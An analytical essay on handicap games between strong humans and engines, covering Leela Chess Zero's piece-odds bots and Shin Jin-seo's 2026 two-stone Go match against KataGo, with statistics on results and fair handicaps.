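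In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that fast games prove little because blunders are so easy to make, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour instead. Kaufman agreed that these would be more interesting, but said that titled players rarely accept them for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in slow games. In Kaufman's view, a strong grandmaster at 3'+1" plays about as well as a typical 2200-rated player at 30'+10", so predicting the result of a long game from a blitz performance requires subtracting several hundred rating points. Whittington's objection therefore limits what the challenge can show about classical chess, but doesn't affect the finding that most grandmasters can't yet hold their own in blitz with a queen for a knight.

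The next challenge, at two-knight odds, opened on 21 March 2026 at 3'+0". It offered another $300 to the first player with at least ten wins and more wins than losses, in any number of games. Kaufman expected that only a player of about Xiong's level would succeed, although Drozdowski had just beaten the bot convincingly in test games at 3'+1". It is unclear whether anyone has claimed the prize.

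### What a million open games add

When the Lichess bots passed one million games on 6 December 2025, the queen-odds bot had played about 698,000 of them. The knight-odds bot, the rook-odds bot and the bot that gives two or more pieces had each played between 89,000 and 106,000, and the queen-for-knight bot had played about 14,000.

A 16-game match is too short to distinguish a human who wins one game in 50 from one who wins one in 500, so measuring such rare wins takes many more games. After the node limit went up during the Benjamin match, the knight-odds bot lost only two of its next 1,700 or so games, excluding three it lost on time because of crashes and restarts. At 3'+2", it scored 137.5–2.5 against players with Lichess blitz ratings between 2600 and 2800, according to Kaufman.

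Between November 2024 and late January 2025, the queen-odds bot won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 one-minute games in open play against opponents with Lichess bullet ratings over 3000. Its opponents averaged about 3100, which gives it a performance rating of roughly 3350, level with the highest-rated human on Lichess's bullet rating list. Kaufman suggested that Magnus Carlsen would be a fair opponent under those conditions. Blass doubted that the best player at ordinary chess would also be the best at bullet with a huge head start, where quick mouse work matters.

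Individual wins against the bots are weak evidence, because players can keep trying. The grandmaster David Paravyan played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before winning one, and won a few more out of hundreds. ArnieChipmunk, a titled player on Lichess, needed almost 100 attempts to beat the rook-odds bot. Someone with a 2% chance in each game has an 87% chance of winning at least once in 100 games. A record of every attempt avoids this problem, but it still includes games by players who were experimenting, tired or quick to resign when the game went wrong.

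The bots also changed too much over time for a single average to be useful. Leela Chess Zero put the first queen-odds bot at about 1800 on Lichess in rapid games. By December 2025, Kaufman thought a human had to be almost as strong as an international master to break even with its successor in blitz. The faster time control explains only part of that difference, so any comparison between players needs to account for when they played.

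### Kaufman's estimates of a fair handicap

Most of these estimates come from Kaufman, who also runs the bots on home computers, writes their opening book, tunes their settings and decides which new networks to use, as Kaufman explained in 2025. The games are public, so others can check the scores, as Blass did with the Israeli grandmaster's. The choices of which games to count and how to convert between time controls are harder to check.

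After Jerusalem, Kaufman estimated that rook odds would be fair for a player rated about 2400 at a classical time control, and knight odds for one rated about 2600. With 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, the human would need a rating about 100 points higher. The same applies to Fischer Random chess, in which the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order.

The rook figure has reasonable support from the 31 games in Jerusalem, particularly those against titled players. The knight figure rests on only ten games, eight against Benjamin, which Leela lost by a point, and two in Jerusalem. Kaufman took the win against Ben Ari as confirmation, but one game is weak evidence. Against a 2463-rated player, a bot with a performance rating of 2600 would score 69% on average and a bot rated 2463 would score 50%, so a single win is only slightly more likely for the stronger bot.

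The results also led Kaufman to revise the values of the missing pieces. If removing the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, a knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 or slightly more, and a queen 8. Kaufman argued that the familiar values of 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen apply to endgames and are too high for the start of the game. On the revised scale, a rook is closer to one knight than to two, which fits the estimated break-even ratings of about 2600 for a knight, 2400 for a rook and 2000 for two knights. The values also depend on the bots' training. Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks, but nobody had yet trained a network specifically for two-rook odds.

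## Go games against professionals

### The distance to perfect play

Long before programs could beat them, Go professionals guessed how many handicap stones they would need against a "god of Go" who never makes a mistake, and their answers usually ranged from two to four. In *Code Name*, a forum discussion started by xela (2026), one member recalled a remark by Go Seigen, often regarded as the strongest player of the twentieth century. He reportedly said that against a god the result would be uncertain with two stones, that he would be quite sure of winning with three, and that he would bet his life on it with four. The member was quoting from memory and only thought that the remark was Go Seigen's.

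At antti's values, two to four stones are worth about 21 to 51 points, so the guess implies that a top professional loses that many points a game through mistakes. A perfect player is a more useful yardstick in Go than in chess, where every move loses for a side that starts a knight down. In Go, a perfect player who is behind can still aim for the best available score and will gain points from each mistake without setting traps. A perfect player who also knew which mistakes the opponent tended to make could give even more stones.

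### Handicap games before 2026

Programs began giving stones to strong players soon after overtaking humans in even games. In 2017, accounts linked to the Chinese program FineArt gave opponents two to four stones on the Fox server. event_horizon (2017) listed the accounts in *FineArt playing on Fox with 2-4 Handicaps against 9d players*, and another forum member reported scores of 68–22 and 19–12 in the program's favour for two of them. Those scores combine different handicaps, and few of the opponents were professionals. The professionals who played at two or three stones were mostly inactive or low-rated.

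Golaxy, another Chinese program, played much stronger opponents in 2018 but gave them only half a stone. Hane reported in *Golaxy vs Top Players 30 Handicap Games* that it played White without komi in 30 games against top professionals and one amateur and won them all. Even players with a 10% chance in each game would lose all 30 only about 4% of the time, so the handicap was clearly too small. The Chinese professional Xie Ke beat Golaxy soon afterwards by killing a group late in the game. A forum member suggested that top humans would need two stones plus 7.5 points for an even game, which is about 29 points by antti's table.

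Lee Sedol, the Korean professional who lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, ended his career in December 2019 with three games against the Korean program HanDol. He took two stones in the first game but gave HanDol the full komi of 7.5 points, which cut his head start to about 14 points. He won after HanDol misjudged a fight. The handicap depended on the previous result, so the second game was even, and Lee lost it. He had two stones again for the third game and lost that too.

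KataGo played handicap games against the Japanese professional Nakane in 2024. Based on those games, xela expected a new program to start by giving professionals three or four stones, but didn't give the scores.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark the tenth anniversary of Lee's match with AlphaGo. Shin took two stones in every game. He lost the first and won the next two.

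| Game | Date | Moves | Result | Points KataGo made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | at least the whole lead |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 | about 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 | about 7 |

The last column assumes that Shin started each game 18.5 points ahead. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report from 观察者网, gives this figure for the third game. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report on the second game in the newspaper 羊城晚报, gives about 17 points. Both figures are below the 21.5 points in antti's table. KataGo's direct estimate was also lower than antti's figure at nine stones, so the method may explain part of the difference.

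Lantz, in *go lives*, calls two stones "only a slight advantage", worth roughly one extra move. The comparison with one move is fair, but 18 points is an enormous lead between professionals. At the start of the third game, Black's estimated chance of winning was 99%, which would be about right if both players were equally strong.

Shin also had far more time, with five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move in overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, according to *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a machine-written DoNews brief. Efimenko (2026), in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, describes the time advantage as part of an attempt to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

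That advantage was large in the second game, which lasted about 4 hours and 50 minutes. KataGo's 145 moves can have taken at most 48 minutes, so Shin used about four hours, or 100 seconds per move.

Few people expected Shin to win the match. According to 观察者网, Korean observers thought a single win would count as a success, and the newspaper Chosun Ilbo pointed out that KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly in earlier two-stone games. Shin had hoped to win all three games, but after losing the first he thought even one win would be difficult.

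Some reports left out the handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention it in the headline or the opening lines, which describe Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, which he played with two handicap stones. Amateurs had already beaten earlier versions in even games by luring them into a rare kind of position that the network misjudged. Shin didn't use that trick. He told 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, that he had chosen the two stones himself and that humans still can't hold out against KataGo in even games.

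### How Shin kept the lead

A player who starts 18 points ahead can win by losing fewer than 18 points over the whole game, without outplaying KataGo anywhere. Most of the danger is in fighting, where two groups of stones are at risk of capture and a single misreading can lose 20 points or more. Once an area is settled, the player has little left to lose there.

Shin didn't play this way in the first game. According to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子不敌KataGo，首局245手投子*, KataGo chose an unusual opening and later took control by calculating better. According to Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, Shin counterattacked early and KataGo's reply was decisive. Shin said after the match that copying AI moves had led to heavy fighting and easy losses.

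In the second game he used a long joseki, a standard sequence of corner moves that gives both players an equal result. Most joseki last only a handful of moves, but this one, the flying knife, has variations of 50 moves or more. Playing it out preserves Black's original lead and fills a large part of the board, which leaves White less room to catch up. KataGo could have left the sequence early to keep the game open, but only by playing moves it rated slightly worse.

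The middle of the game was harder. KataGo attacked, and Shin said that at one point he thought he was losing. According to DoNews, the engine's estimate of his chance of winning never fell below 89%. Both can be true, because the estimate assumes that Black will keep playing as well as the engine, and Shin had to find those moves himself. He did, and then played the endgame accurately enough to win by 4.5 points.

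Another difficulty, according to 羊城晚报, is that when KataGo starts a fight or leaves one of its own weak groups undefended, the human has to assume the engine has already worked out a good continuation. A professional might test another human's judgement in such a position, but against KataGo it is safer to avoid the fight.

The third game was quieter. Both players began by taking territory, and at move 80 Shin attacked, building a large framework of black stones from the top of the board towards the centre. He turned most of it into territory and spent the rest of the game counting carefully. He told Kim that before move 100 he felt sure of winning, because the outlines of the territories were unlikely to change much.

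Live in the Future subtracts the winning margins from the opening lead and concludes that the gap between Shin and KataGo depends on style, ranging from as little as 7 points when Shin didn't fight to more than 18 when he did. The subtraction is useful, but the margins are an imprecise measure of skill. A player with a safe lead will often give up a point or two to remove a risk, which shrinks the margin, and Shin was also learning how to play KataGo as the match went on. If the first game counts as 18.5 points, KataGo made up an average of about 13 points a game, but that is a minimum because Shin resigned instead of playing to the end.

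### The GreenSpot test

Three months earlier, professionals had played a different program at larger handicaps. In January 2026, *10 Years Since AlphaGo, Code Name* (2026) announced Code Name: BlueSpot, a project in which a new Go program would play top professionals in a series of matches, with the handicap changing according to the results. The organisers held a public test on 14 April with a program called GreenSpot, which ran on a single graphics card.

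xela counted seven games from the record on the server:

| Handicap stones | Games | Won by the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

Short time limits may partly explain why these results suggest a much larger gap than Shin's match does, with professionals struggling even at five stones. They had only five minutes each, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. A player in overtime loses a period only when a move takes longer than 30 seconds. The professionals therefore had little time to check whether a group was safe, and one of the seven games ended in a loss on time.

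Professionals also have little practice at receiving stones. They play each other on even terms and usually take White in handicap games, against amateurs. With five stones, Black does best to play solidly and connect weak groups, even if that loses some points. One spectator who reviewed the two five-stone losses found elementary mistakes in the first, such as saving four unimportant stones instead of protecting at least 30 points of territory. The spectator thought Black played the second game more solidly and lost it mostly through poor judgement of the whole board. Professionals who had trained with large handicaps would probably have done better.

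The professionals won the only game at four stones but lost two of the three at five, where the larger head start should have helped them. Chance could easily produce this in seven games, and differences in the players' strength may also have contributed, since xela didn't get their names. The test shows that a program on modest hardware can beat some professionals at five stones in fast games, but it doesn't establish a reliable break-even handicap.

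### Why two stones were enough

According to a 2022 estimate, KataGo was more than 600 Elo points stronger than the best human when it examined only 512 playouts (simulated continuations) per move. A 600-point lead gives an expected score of 97%. European amateur ratings count each handicap stone as 100 points. On that scale Shin would have needed about six stones, but he won with two.

Much of the discrepancy probably comes from converting Elo to stones. An Elo difference measures how often one player beats another, whereas stones measure by how many points, so the conversion depends on how much the score varies from game to game. A 600 Elo advantage means winning about 97% of games. If the margin follows a normal distribution, this requires an average margin of about 1.9 standard deviations. For amateurs whose margins have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 37 points, or roughly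 three stones. For players accurate enough to bring the standard deviation down to 7 points, it is only 13 points, or one stone.

The standard deviations in this example are illustrative, but the effect is real. Small leads become harder to overturn as play improves, which is also why a knight is worth far more Elo between masters than between children. A new version of KataGo that gains half a point a game over the previous one may beat it often and so earn a much higher rating, but it is still only about half a point better against a human.

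The 600-point estimate also depends on games between programs, because no human has played enough games without handicap against full-strength KataGo to measure the gap directly. Each program's rating comes from its results against slightly weaker ones, down to a level where humans can compete. Any advantage that works only against similar programs adds to the estimated gap. In chess, search-contempt likewise gained much more against one program than against people.

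KataGo's style probably also helped Shin. Like an ordinary chess engine, it chooses moves assuming the opponent will reply well, whereas a human giving two stones would complicate the game and hope for mistakes. According to Live in the Future, Shin told the Korea Economic Daily that "AI's weakness is that it is too perfect" and that KataGo won't take a low-probability gamble even when it is behind. KataGo has settings that make it play more aggressively in handicap games. Its unusual opening in the first game may have come from such a setting, but the third game was plain, and it is unclear which settings the organisers used.

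The 20-second limit is a weaker explanation. Four RTX 3090 cards can run tens of thousands of playouts in that time, far more than the 512 used for the 2022 estimate. KataGo should have been stronger in Seoul than the estimate implies, even without four years of improvements to its network. More time would have helped it a little. Shin's five hours probably mattered more, since human ratings come mostly from games with less time.

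Shin's strength can't explain much of the discrepancy either, since he was already the top-ranked human in 2022. But most other professionals would probably need more than two stones under the same conditions, perhaps three, because Shin is well ahead of them. He leads the next player by more than 100 points on a widely used rating list, and in a 2022 Korean study cited by Live in the Future, 37.5% of his moves matched KataGo's first choice, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals.

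Luck may also have contributed to the result. If Shin's true chance in each two-stone game had been 20%, he would still have won at least two out of three about 10% of the time. Two wins in three games are statistically compatible with any chance between roughly 9% and 99%. He won the third game with most of the lead intact, which makes the lower end of that range less likely, but he might still need somewhat more than two stones to win half his games.

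### Whether a program could give Shin three stones

Some Go players think a program trained for handicap games could beat Shin even if he had three stones. Leela's odds networks are the precedent in chess, but KataGo has had no equivalent training. Live in the Future also predicts that such training could widen the gap again.

A third stone adds about 13.5 points by antti's table, so Black would start more than 30 points ahead. To catch up, White would have to gain roughly twice as many points as KataGo did in the second game. It would need to start fights that are slightly unsound but hard for a human to judge, and leave a long joseki early when Black is trying to fill the board.

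Shin's method would make this difficult. A chess player who is a knight up still has to avoid a tactical disaster on every move until the game is won, while Black in Go can close off areas one by one, each of which reduces what White can still win back. With five hours to check the remaining fights, a professional might lose very little to traps. The chess bots did best in blitz, and their advantage shrank at classical time controls.

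GreenSpot is the closest thing to a test so far. Some spectators thought its moves looked like traps for human opponents, though the organisers hadn't explained how they trained it. Its only win at three stones came when its opponent ran out of time, and it lost its only game at four stones.

이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) reports that Shin said after the match that he would like to try again from a less favourable position. The head of the company that co-sponsored the match plans to hold it again in 2027, and a rematch could provide better evidence. A smaller handicap against the same KataGo would show how much of the two-stone lead Shin needs, but only games against a program trained to give stones could show whether three would be enough.
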